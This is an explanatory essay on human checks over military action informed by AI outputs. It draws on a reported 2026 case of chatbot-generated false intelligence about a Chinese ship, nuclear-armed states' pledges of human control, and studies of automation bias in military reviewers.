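# Human checks on military action when AI supplies the information

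## The Chinese ship report of 2026 and the path from machine output to military order

Armed forces collect far more information than their staff can read, including satellite pictures, radar tracks, intercepted calls, shipping records and public websites. Since the late 2010s, they have used artificial intelligence (AI) to sort and summarise this material and draw conclusions from it. Machine-generated information (any finding, identification, warning or summary that an AI system produced or helped to produce) therefore reaches people who can order the boarding of a ship, an air strike or, at the extreme, a nuclear launch. If that information is wrong, they may use force against another state on false grounds.

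Governments, officers and researchers have proposed several safeguards: a human decision before any use of force, confirmation from a separate source, more than one sign-off, higher approval for graver actions, more time to decide, and agreements between rival states. Most of these involve a person, but a person who authorises an action has not necessarily checked the information behind it. In the spring of 2026, an American operation against a Chinese ship nearly went ahead. Many people had worked on preparing it, but apparently nobody had checked the information until shortly before the planned boarding.

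### What CNN's sources described

CNN made the episode public on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military began to plan an interception.

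The report began when a special operations analyst, who had intelligence about the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo, asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source intelligence, which anyone can obtain, with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions, and answered that the cargo belonged to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like any other intelligence product.

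Just before the planned operation, officials reexamined the report. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, so they called off the boarding.

CNN relied on four unnamed people, according to the passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). All four described plans to intercept the ship, but the most alarming details had only two sources each. Two people said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of them and a third person said that military aircraft were in the air.

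The most widely repeated claim, that the report "almost started a war", comes from a single source, who also called the report "entirely false". Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, attributed the remark to more than one CNN source, and some headlines stated it as fact. CNN itself wrote more cautiously that any American operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict. *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, in the trade publication The Maritime Executive, says such an operation would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances. That milder estimate fits the evidence better, because CNN's sources described American preparations, and how Beijing would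 have responded is a guess.

Secondary accounts also differ on who found the error. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says a special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. According to CNN, the analyst wrote the report, and other officials "dug deeper" and found the error. The Jerusalem Post seems to have misread CNN's text. The difference matters because, in CNN's version, the analyst who made the error did not catch it.

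### What remains unknown

No published account names the ship. CNN could not learn what it was actually carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted that CNN did not specify its destination. The reporting does not establish whose weapons programme the analyst had in mind, so it does not show that the supposed components were for Iran.

*AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may matter less than it seems, because a former senior official described the government's internal tools as mostly copies of commercial ones (CNN, quoted in Ornedo, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, 2026).

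No official has confirmed or denied the episode. A Defense Department official told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operational planning. Schuler wrote that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific had not responded to CNN, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reported that they declined to comment. The public record still consists of what four anonymous people told two reporters.

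The available accounts don't explain why the intelligence got a second look, and this is the most important missing detail for judging the safeguards. People did catch the error, and The Maritime Executive treated the outcome as wasted effort rather than disaster. If staff routinely re-examine the intelligence behind every boarding, the process has a working check, though a late one, but if somebody merely happened to be curious, the next false report may get through. CNN's sources offered some evidence for the second possibility. They said that AI adoption in the military is decentralised, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce, and that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. They also warned that pressure to produce intelligence faster could lead analysts to accept an AI's conclusions without enough checking.

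### Seven steps from data to action

A series of steps common to most military operations lay between the raw material and the boarding party. The table lists them in simplified form. Real staffs run several steps at once and return to earlier ones, and who can halt the process varies by command.

| Step | Where AI can enter | Who can stop the process | The Chinese ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Sorting images, translating intercepts, tracking ships from public data | Collectors who discard or query a doubtful item | Intelligence on the manifest, public data and intercepts already existed |
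| Analysis | Combining sources and drawing a conclusion | The analyst, by reading the underlying material | The chatbot misidentified the cargo; the analyst did not notice |
| Written report | Drafting, summarising, formatting | The analyst, or an editor who asks for the evidence | The analyst used AI again to produce a standard report |
| Circulation | Routing, ranking, summarising for busy readers | Any recipient who asks where the claim came from | The report spread within the military |
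| Planning | Proposing targets, forces and timings | Planners and their intelligence staff | Forces prepared; officials re-examined the report before the operation |
| Order | Briefing a commander or political leader, comparing options | The commander or leader, and their advisers | Unknown whether anyone had given the final order to board |
| Action | Guiding or firing a weapon | Crews and their commanders, until recall becomes impossible | Did not take place |

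Actors outside the United States also use AI at the collection step. A week before CNN's story, Schuler's outlet, gCaptain, reported a disclosure by the AI company Anthropic that an Iran-linked actor had used its Claude models to help build software that located US naval forces. The software used public information, including ship and aircraft transponder identifiers and searches for commercial satellite images. An error in such a system could place a warship in the wrong location or identify a civilian vessel as a warship.

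In the ship case, as far as anyone has reported, the error arose during analysis, when the chatbot drew a faulty link between the manifest and the intercepts. Nobody has shown that the manifest was forged or the intercepts corrupt. Such a link is hard for a reader to spot, because a conclusion that draws on both public data and secret intercepts can look as though two sources support it, when here they agreed only in the chatbot's output.

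The second use of AI contributed no evidence, but it may have done as much damage. Officers who read a standard intelligence report can reasonably assume that a trained person weighed the sources. A chatbot transcript pasted into an email would have prompted questions that a properly formatted report did not. Distance may have made this worse. Raw Story reported that the analyst was at Special Operations Command Pacific, but the ship was in the Middle East, where US Central Command is responsible for American forces. If Raw Story is right, the people preparing the boarding probably worked far from the one person who knew how the report was produced.

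People later in the path have more authority to halt an operation but know less about the evidence. The analyst could have opened the manifest but had no command over aircraft. A commander could have grounded the aircraft but would normally have seen only a finished report, or a briefing based on one. Someone near the end of the path can stop an operation for many good reasons, such as weather, legal doubt or political consequences, and still have no way of noticing that the report is wrong about the cargo. To notice that, somebody has to go back to the analysis, as the officials in this case eventually did.

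AI is also moving into the later steps. According to Schuler's summary, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 covers battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which means finding a target and attacking it. *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the ranking minority members of two House committees had asked for a closed-door briefing, with questions about vendor contracts, cybersecurity safeguards and the retention of AI-related documents. The request shows that they are concerned, but it is little evidence of how the president uses AI. Still, if a leader consults a chatbot when deciding on an operation, a new error can enter at that point, after every analyst and planner has finished.

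The ship report was a false positive, a report of a threat that does not exist. A false negative is a real threat that goes unreported. A staff that demands more proof before raising an alarm will usually have fewer false positives but more false negatives. The same Defense Department official told the Daily Beast that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is 300 and that one assessment in a hundred reports a threat that is not there. Staff would then produce three false positives a day, or nearly 1,100 a year. Someone would stop almost all of them, but a single one could lead to an operation if it arrived in the right format, in wartime, about a ship within reach.

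Targeting errors can also happen when correct information exists but doesn't reach the decision. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported on AI-assisted targeting in which the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme to apply AI to drone footage, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled barely being able to find people for such jobs in 2017. The specialists who would do the verifying were already scarce before the software spread.

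### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually classify systems by the role a person has when force is about to be used. With a human in the loop, the action cannot happen until a person selects or authorises it, as when a drone's crew must release the weapon. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Some warships carry guns that can engage incoming missiles this way, because a sailor could not aim and fire in time. With a human out of the loop, the system selects and attacks a target, and nobody can intervene.

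These terms describe the end of the path, and by their measure the Chinese ship operation was entirely human. A person questioned the chatbot, a person sent out the report, people planned the interception, and armed service members would have boarded the ship. No autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets without further human input, was involved. A rule that a human must authorise every use of force would not have changed the plan.

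Human authorisation still had some value. Boarding a ship takes crews, aircraft and preparation, and those hours gave officials the chance to look again. If a machine had been able to act on the report as soon as it arrived, nobody would have had time to find the error. But somebody still had to use that chance to examine the evidence, and according to Ornedo, one of CNN's sources complained of seeing no real guidance on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on one's own side. The analyst's acceptance of the answer looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong, though the analyst's own version of events has not come out.

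The chatbot's role was closer to that of a decision-support system, software that gathers and analyses data and suggests targets or actions but does not itself use force. Even this label fits loosely, because according to the published accounts, the chatbot identified a cargo and people decided that it called for a boarding. Much of the current scrutiny concerns tools used closer to the final military order. For example, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) sets out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Questions about targeting software might not cover a general-purpose chatbot that an analyst uses to interpret a shipping document. Such chatbots are becoming ordinary office tools. The memo announcing Hegseth's strategy, which The Jerusalem Post quoted by way of CNN, promised leading AI models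 to three million civilian and military personnel at all classification levels. Any of them could in principle use a chatbot to produce a similar report.

### Actions that can start a conflict between states

Inadvertent escalation is movement towards war that no government intended. In the ship case, Washington would have intended the boarding but presumably nothing more. Beijing would have seen armed Americans take control of a commercial vessel on a false charge during a regional war, and could not easily have told whether the charge was an honest mistake or a pretext. Each government could then have responded deliberately to the other's last move, even though the exchange had begun with an error several moves earlier.

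Most intelligence errors cannot set off such a sequence, because they lead to nothing that another state would notice. The dangerous ones lead to a few kinds of action, the mildest of which is boarding or seizing a ship. On the high seas, a ship is under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship may board it without consent only on narrow grounds such as piracy. The law of naval warfare gives a state at war a wider right to stop neutral merchant ships that it reasonably suspects of carrying contraband to the enemy. The United States might therefore have had a legal argument for the interception, and that argument would have depended on the suspicion created by the false report.

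A boarding party can open the containers and find out what a ship is carrying. An agreed inspection in port can do the same with less force. In 1993, the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, China accepted an inspection in a Saudi port, and the inspectors found no such ingredients. American intelligence had made this mistake without AI, and the dispute stayed diplomatic.

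A missile or air strike across a border is harder to reverse. It kills people, may destroy the evidence that would have exposed a mistake, and puts the other government under pressure to respond. The risk is that the information about the target's identity or location is wrong. Shooting down an aircraft also depends on identifying the target, often from a moving dot on a radar screen, and a crew that mistakes an airliner for a bomber cannot undo the mistake. Before a state retaliates with a destructive cyber operation, such as one that wrecks equipment or disables a power grid, it must decide who was behind the earlier intrusion. If it decides wrongly, it will attack a state that had done nothing.

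None of these actions leads to war automatically. Turkey shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border in 2015, and the two governments kept the dispute to sanctions and angry words. Whether a conflict escalates depends largely on who the parties are, what else is happening and whether anyone has died. A nuclear launch leaves far less room for such restraint. A government could launch because satellites and radars had falsely indicated an attack, and no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

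## What nuclear-armed states have promised about human control

Governments have responded to the danger of a launch on false warning mainly by promising that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made a statement to this effect, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a survey that the American advocacy group last reviewed in July 2026. The statements sound alike but cover different parts of nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Several cover only the final decision, which people controlled anyway in the case of the Chinese ship.

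### Deciding, executing and informing

Suppose a state's satellites and radars detect something that may be an attack. Computers and staff work out what it is, and officers report to the country's leader, who decides whether to respond. If the leader decides to launch, staff authenticate and transmit the order, and crews in silos, submarines or aircraft carry it out.

The simplest promise is that a human will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but it permits any amount of automation before and after the decision.

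A government can also promise that humans will carry out the decision, so that no weapon is launched until someone acts on the order. This protects against a faulty or hacked launch system, and in principle it lets a crew refuse. But crews can't easily question the reason for an order. They check that it is authentic, and an order from a president who believes a false warning would pass that check.

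Machine-generated warning is used before the president's decision, in the steps that inform it: detecting an object, classifying it, judging how reliable the classification is, and telling the president. A promise of human control covers this warning only if it applies to those steps. Without such a promise, a president can decide in person and crews can launch by hand in response to an attack that exists only in a computer's output.

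### The American, British and French texts

In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the most broadly worded promise. In *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they promised that people would control, and take part in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. They described this as consistent with long-standing policy.

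That October, the Biden administration used nearly the same verbs in its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use.

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower formula in Peru on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting while Biden was president. Humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of a White House statement quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree* (2024). This was the first American-Chinese agreement of its kind, and it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. That headline overstates the agreement, which rules out letting a machine make the decision but leaves open what AI may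 do before and after it.

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act passed in December 2024, the U.S. Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", meaning that nothing happens unless a person acts. The same sentence protects the validation of communications from command authorities, but these are orders going out to the forces, not warnings coming in. Elsewhere in the section, Congress treated early warning as an opportunity, writing that AI could strengthen the security of early-warning networks and that the military must take particular care not to expose its most critical strategic assets. The provision contains no reporting duty and no penalty.

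In its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference, the Trump administration committed to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions, according to the Arms Control Association, which quotes the sentence. The commitment returns to the two verbs used in 2022, "informing" and "executing". The United States told the conference that it had recently released the report and held a side event to discuss it.

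| Text | Exact words | What a human must do, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Control and take part in every critical action before and after the decision |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" | Be in the loop for every such action |
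| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use" | Take the decision |
| U.S. Congress, Section 1638, December 2024 | "in execution of decisions" | Carry out the decision |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "for informing and executing" | Be in the loop for informing and for executing |

The 2026 sentence omits the phrase "all actions critical to", which appears in the 2022 texts. If a warning depends on ten critical actions, the 2022 texts require a human for all ten. Under the newer wording, a government could argue that one officer anywhere in the process is enough. This may be reading too much into a shortened sentence. The Arms Control Association treats the report as a reaffirmation of existing policy, and "in all cases" is firmer than anything in the older versions. Still, the 2026 text would give an official more room to automate part of the warning process.

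Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 also promises "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This wording leaves room for AI in those systems and guarantees human control at the political level, not at the level of radar operators. France's report to the 2026 conference refers back to the joint commitment of 2022.

### The other nuclear-armed states

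In its report to the same conference, Russia said it ensures that human involvement and judgment play a decisive role "in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the highest military and political leadership. That field presumably includes early warning. But people could have a decisive role at some stages without having one at every stage, so the statement leaves unclear whether a person must check a warning before it reaches the Kremlin.

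Russia has also resisted more exact language. In a comment to the United Nations in December 2024, it accepted human control over AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint and held that the human decision-maker is responsible for the use of force. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human control and judgement" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them.

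The complaint is fair, since nobody has agreed what makes control meaningful. But "decisive role" has no agreed definition either, and Russia did not propose leaving the terms out only until they are defined. The list also includes the properties that matter most for checking a machine's output. An officer can hardly test a warning without tracing it to the underlying data or finding out why the software raised it.

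China's promises concern the final decision to use weapons. Apart from the statement with Biden, the main text is a November 2025 white paper on arms control, in which Beijing said humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and relevant weapons systems must stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". If a leader ordered a launch because of a false warning, the launch would still be authorised and the leader would still bear responsibility for it.

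A military AI summit in Seoul in September 2024 produced a non-binding text that repeated the broader "informing and executing" pledge, but China did not sign it, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). Two months later, Xi accepted the sentence that covers only the decision. This may mean that Beijing will promise a human decision but does not want limits on how it uses AI in early warning, though China may have objected to something else in the long Seoul document.

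Indian Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that decisions regarding nuclear weapons "will remain under human control". That could include decisions to raise alert levels or move warheads, as well as the decision to launch, but it does not cover the information used to make them.

Pakistan has gone further than its neighbour. It told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", and it urged all nuclear-armed states to endorse the principle. Russia wants to keep the term "meaningful human control" out of agreements. Pakistan also endorsed the Seoul text, making it one of four nuclear-armed states, with the United States, Britain and France, that the Arms Control Association lists as having accepted the word "informing".

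The survey has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel has for decades neither confirmed nor denied that it has nuclear weapons, and a public promise about who controls them would confirm that it does. North Korea has rejected negotiations on its weapons since talks broke down in 2019, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes. North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un sole command, but also provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not mention AI, and "automatic" may refer to standing orders for officers. Even so, the provision is hard to reconcile with a promise that a person will assess the evidence at the time.

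### What AI is to do in early warning and communications

None of these commitments forbids AI in nuclear command and control, and American officers have said publicly that they want it there. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reported on a panel of Air Force and Space Force officers and collected earlier remarks by General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces.

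Cotton wanted AI for planning and intelligence. Without it, he said, terabytes of data would "hit the floor". When a president says what he wants done, Cotton would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He insisted on a human decision and denied that the command had, or would ever have, anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. But a tool that prepares options for a president still informs the decision, and the president may never consider an option it leaves out.

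Major General Ty Neuman, who directed strategic plans at Air Force Global Strike Command, said AI should pick the fastest and most secure route through the communications network when the president's order goes out to a bomber, submarine or missile crew. He said a human operator could not tell which of a hundred possible paths an enemy had compromised. People would still send the order and act on it, so the principle in Section 1638 would still be met. But nobody could check the routing in time, and a routing error might delay an order to stop.

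Colonel Ryan Rose of Space Systems Command described more ordinary uses of AI, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance and spotting trends in cybersecurity. Rose acknowledged that AI in these systems brings risks and expressed confidence in testing, validation and oversight.

The panel's reassurances mostly concerned the final decision. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara said that a human, the president, would always decide whether to use the weapon. TWZ summarised the officers' position as a human "in or at least on the loop". That is looser than the government's later promise of a human in the loop in all cases, because a person on the loop does not have to approve anything.

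Early warning got less attention. None of these officers described an AI that classifies incoming missiles, so their remarks are not evidence that the United States uses one. The closest publicly known example is AI that helps monitor American airspace, which TWZ mentions briefly. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, counts this as a sign that AI has already entered early warning. However, watching for stray aircraft is much easier than recognising a missile attack, and AI has far more examples of it to learn from.

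Software can search sensor data faster than people, which could give leaders more time to decide when they have only minutes. It might also recognise a harmless event that tired staff would mistake for an attack. Higgins accepts these benefits but points out that training data is scarce, because nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks from which a detection system could learn. Developers would have to rely on tests, exercises and simulations, and could not be sure how the system would behave in a real attack. Higgins adds that human control of the launch decision may not prevent a disaster if people have grown used to trusting the machine.

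### A radar track, an officer and a president

Whether the promise about informing offers any protection depends on what counts as human control of information. Imagine that a radar picks up a fragment of an old rocket high over the Arctic, and an AI classifies it as a ballistic missile heading for the United States. The officer on duty sees the label and a confidence figure, and relays the warning. The president orders a launch, and crews carry it out.

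In this scenario, a human made the decision and humans carried it out. The United States therefore clearly complied with both the Biden–Xi statement and Section 1638, even though it started a nuclear war by mistake.

The government could also reasonably argue that it had kept the 2022 promise. The Pentagon wrote its 2012 definition of a human in the loop for weapons. Applied to warnings, the definition would require a person to pass on each alert before it reached the president, and here a person did. Computers have also processed missile-warning data for decades. If machine classification alone broke the promise, the three governments were already breaking it on the day they made it, yet they called it long-standing policy and can hardly have meant a policy they were not following.

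But the 2022 wording requires human control for *all* actions critical to informing the decision, and classification was surely one of them, because it identified a moving dot as an attack. The officer controlled only the transmission of the result. The governments also wrote "control and involvement", and "control" would be redundant if it were enough for somebody to be present. Engineers could write down the rules the old computers used to sort tracks, say by speed and altitude, and staff could work out why an alarm had gone off. The reasons for an alarm are much harder to work out when a system has learned its own patterns from data.

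Neuman's remarks on the panel support this stricter reading. He argued that AI is only as good as the data fed into it, and that if the data are corrupted, nobody can tell whether the output is sound. He concluded that a human must be in the loop to make sure the data are exactly right. An officer who sees only a label and a percentage cannot check this, and if corrupted data really are undetectable, a better-equipped officer might fail too.

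The stricter reading seems better. A promise to control information should require that the officer be able to look at the radar data, ask what the satellites showed, and then hold the alert back or send it on marked as unconfirmed. It should not require the officer to redo every calculation by hand, and the government still keeps its promise if an officer with those powers misjudges the track. But it breaks the promise if the officer can only press "send", even if a human is involved at every stage.

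A simple way to tell whether an officer acts as a check on an AI warning system is to ask what happens to the system's errors. Suppose the AI produces ten false missile tracks in a year. If the officer would pass on all ten, the president receives exactly what an automatic feed would have delivered. An officer who would stop nine of them is a check, even though one false warning still gets through.

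The American wording of 2026 is less helpful here because it no longer refers to every critical action, and an officer who relays a warning is arguably a human in the loop for informing the president. A future administration could cite that officer and claim with some justification that it had kept its promise.

A critical action can also take place with no human involved, before the officer receives a warning. Analysts use AI to sort data because they cannot look at all of it, so people will never see much of what it discards. Suppose the software discards as noise a satellite reading that would have contradicted the radar. The officer then has a warning to relay and no sign that anything is wrong with it. Nobody in the command centre would know that the reading had been discarded. If "informing" covers only what reaches the president's staff, the promise does not apply when software discards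 data this way.

### Adoption without definitions or verification

All five nuclear powers recognised under the NPT, along with India and Pakistan, have committed to some form of human control of nuclear weapons. But the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations. It also found that, as of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not holding active talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

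Diplomacy since then has not filled the gap. The 2026 NPT conference had already ended without consensus (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026), so it produced no common text. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but such a channel does not define human control.

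Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin then met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists the text's subjects as nuclear war, United Nations reform, fuel supplies and international courts, and does not mention human control of nuclear weapons among them.

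The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a separate understanding between Trump and Xi. He said humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous for major military actions. His remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), are an American account of a private conversation. The understanding is wider than the Biden–Xi statement because it extends to conventional operations. It is also vaguer, since "involved" could describe an officer who only presses "send". Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

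Even the older, simpler promise may have had no practical effect. The Congressional Research Service wrote in November 2026 that it could not tell whether the United States or China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

Verification would be difficult even between governments that wanted it. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, inspectors could visit bases and count warheads on missiles. Inspectors would have nothing similar to count when checking whether an officer examined a radar track or just forwarded it. The evidence would be in software, logs and training routines inside a state's most secret facilities, and a rival who saw them might learn how to blind or deceive the warning system. Even a successful inspection could soon be out of date, because technicians could change the software the following night. Governments could more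 easily publish their definitions and their doctrine on AI in nuclear systems, as Higgins recommends. Rivals would still have to trust that the doctrine was being followed, but they would know whether "human control" was meant to include the officer at the radar screen.

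## Whether one human reviewer catches a machine's error

The officer at the radar screen is a safeguard only if that officer notices when a warning is wrong. Policies that rely on a human reviewer usually take this for granted. Written out, the argument for a reviewer has five premises:

1. The reviewer can see the evidence behind the machine's output.
2. The reviewer has time to examine it.
3. The reviewer knows something that the machine does not.
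4. The reviewer has the authority to refuse.
5. The reviewer is willing to use that authority.

If any of these five conditions fails, the reviewer has no reliable way to stop an error. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice they tend to fail together, because a crew under attack has less time, sees less and is less inclined to argue. That would raise the overall chance above 59% but concentrate the failures in crises, when a false report is most likely to lead to the use of force.

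### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as the analyst in the Chinese ship case apparently did. In an error of omission, a person misses a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine has the better record. A reviewer with this failing will dismiss correct warnings.

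Psychologists attribute much of automation bias to limited attention, since people give less of it to whatever the machine seems to be handling. Parasuraman and Manzey took this view in a 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. Reviewers may therefore check less carefully as software improves, because staff who have watched a system identify a thousand ships correctly have little reason to look hard at the next one.

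Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested reliance on AI in a military task with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few visible features, and practised five times with feedback. They then classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the source of the recommendation as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

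The predicted chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. Someone who has used a few AI products may trust them, while someone who has studied them knows how they fail. Participants were also more likely to switch if the instructions described the adviser as well tested, and less likely if they had done well in the practice round.

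The curve measures reliance on the advice rather than over-reliance, because the advice was often right and many people who switched were correcting a mistake. There is also little evidence for the top end of the curve, because only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The participants were taking an online survey, so misidentifying a plane could not kill anyone.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring error. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages appear to count all trials with AI advice, including those where the AI was right. For trials where the AI was wrong, the researchers'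 model predicts about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make undue distrust much more common than undue trust. That figure is doubtful because, if it is a share of all trials and the AI was right in about half of them, participants would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who already had the right answer and kept it. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

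### What two crews could see, and how long they had

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado saw a symbol on a screen that appeared to be coming straight at them, received no reply from the aircraft's identification transponder, and had about a minute to decide. British investigators found that the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change.

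Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a combination of human and machine failures, in which an automated aid made an error and established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the authority to hold fire, but they could not see the aircraft, had almost no time and knew nothing that contradicted the symbol. Having a human make the decision therefore added very little protection.

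On the USS Vincennes, the machine's data was more accurate than the crew's reports. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards the ship. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time and had less than four minutes to decide.

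The Navy's investigators concluded that crew members who expected an attack had misread the data under stress and passed on what they thought they saw. The ship's own consoles showed the correct altitude throughout, so giving reviewers access to the evidence does not guarantee that they will take it in. Kahn and colleagues treat the crew's rejection of a correct identification as algorithm aversion, which makes it sound more deliberate than it was.

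AI can also remove evidence before anyone sees it, as in the example of the discarded satellite reading. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) contrasts this with ordinary automation bias, in which a commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. Once software has filtered the material, a reviewer checking whether a target is the right one can compare it only with others that the same software selected.

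### What the reviewer knows that the machine does not

A person who has a separate view of the facts can compare the machine's output with it. In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues put participants in simulated battlefield scenes and asked whether they would shoot (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Some participants had software that labelled the people and objects on screen. In fairly simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference to their choices.

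Intelligence staff seldom have such a direct view. When a chatbot draws a conclusion from documents, the reviewer can often compare it only with their own reasoning, and may skip that reasoning once an answer is available. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Wharton business school researchers Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

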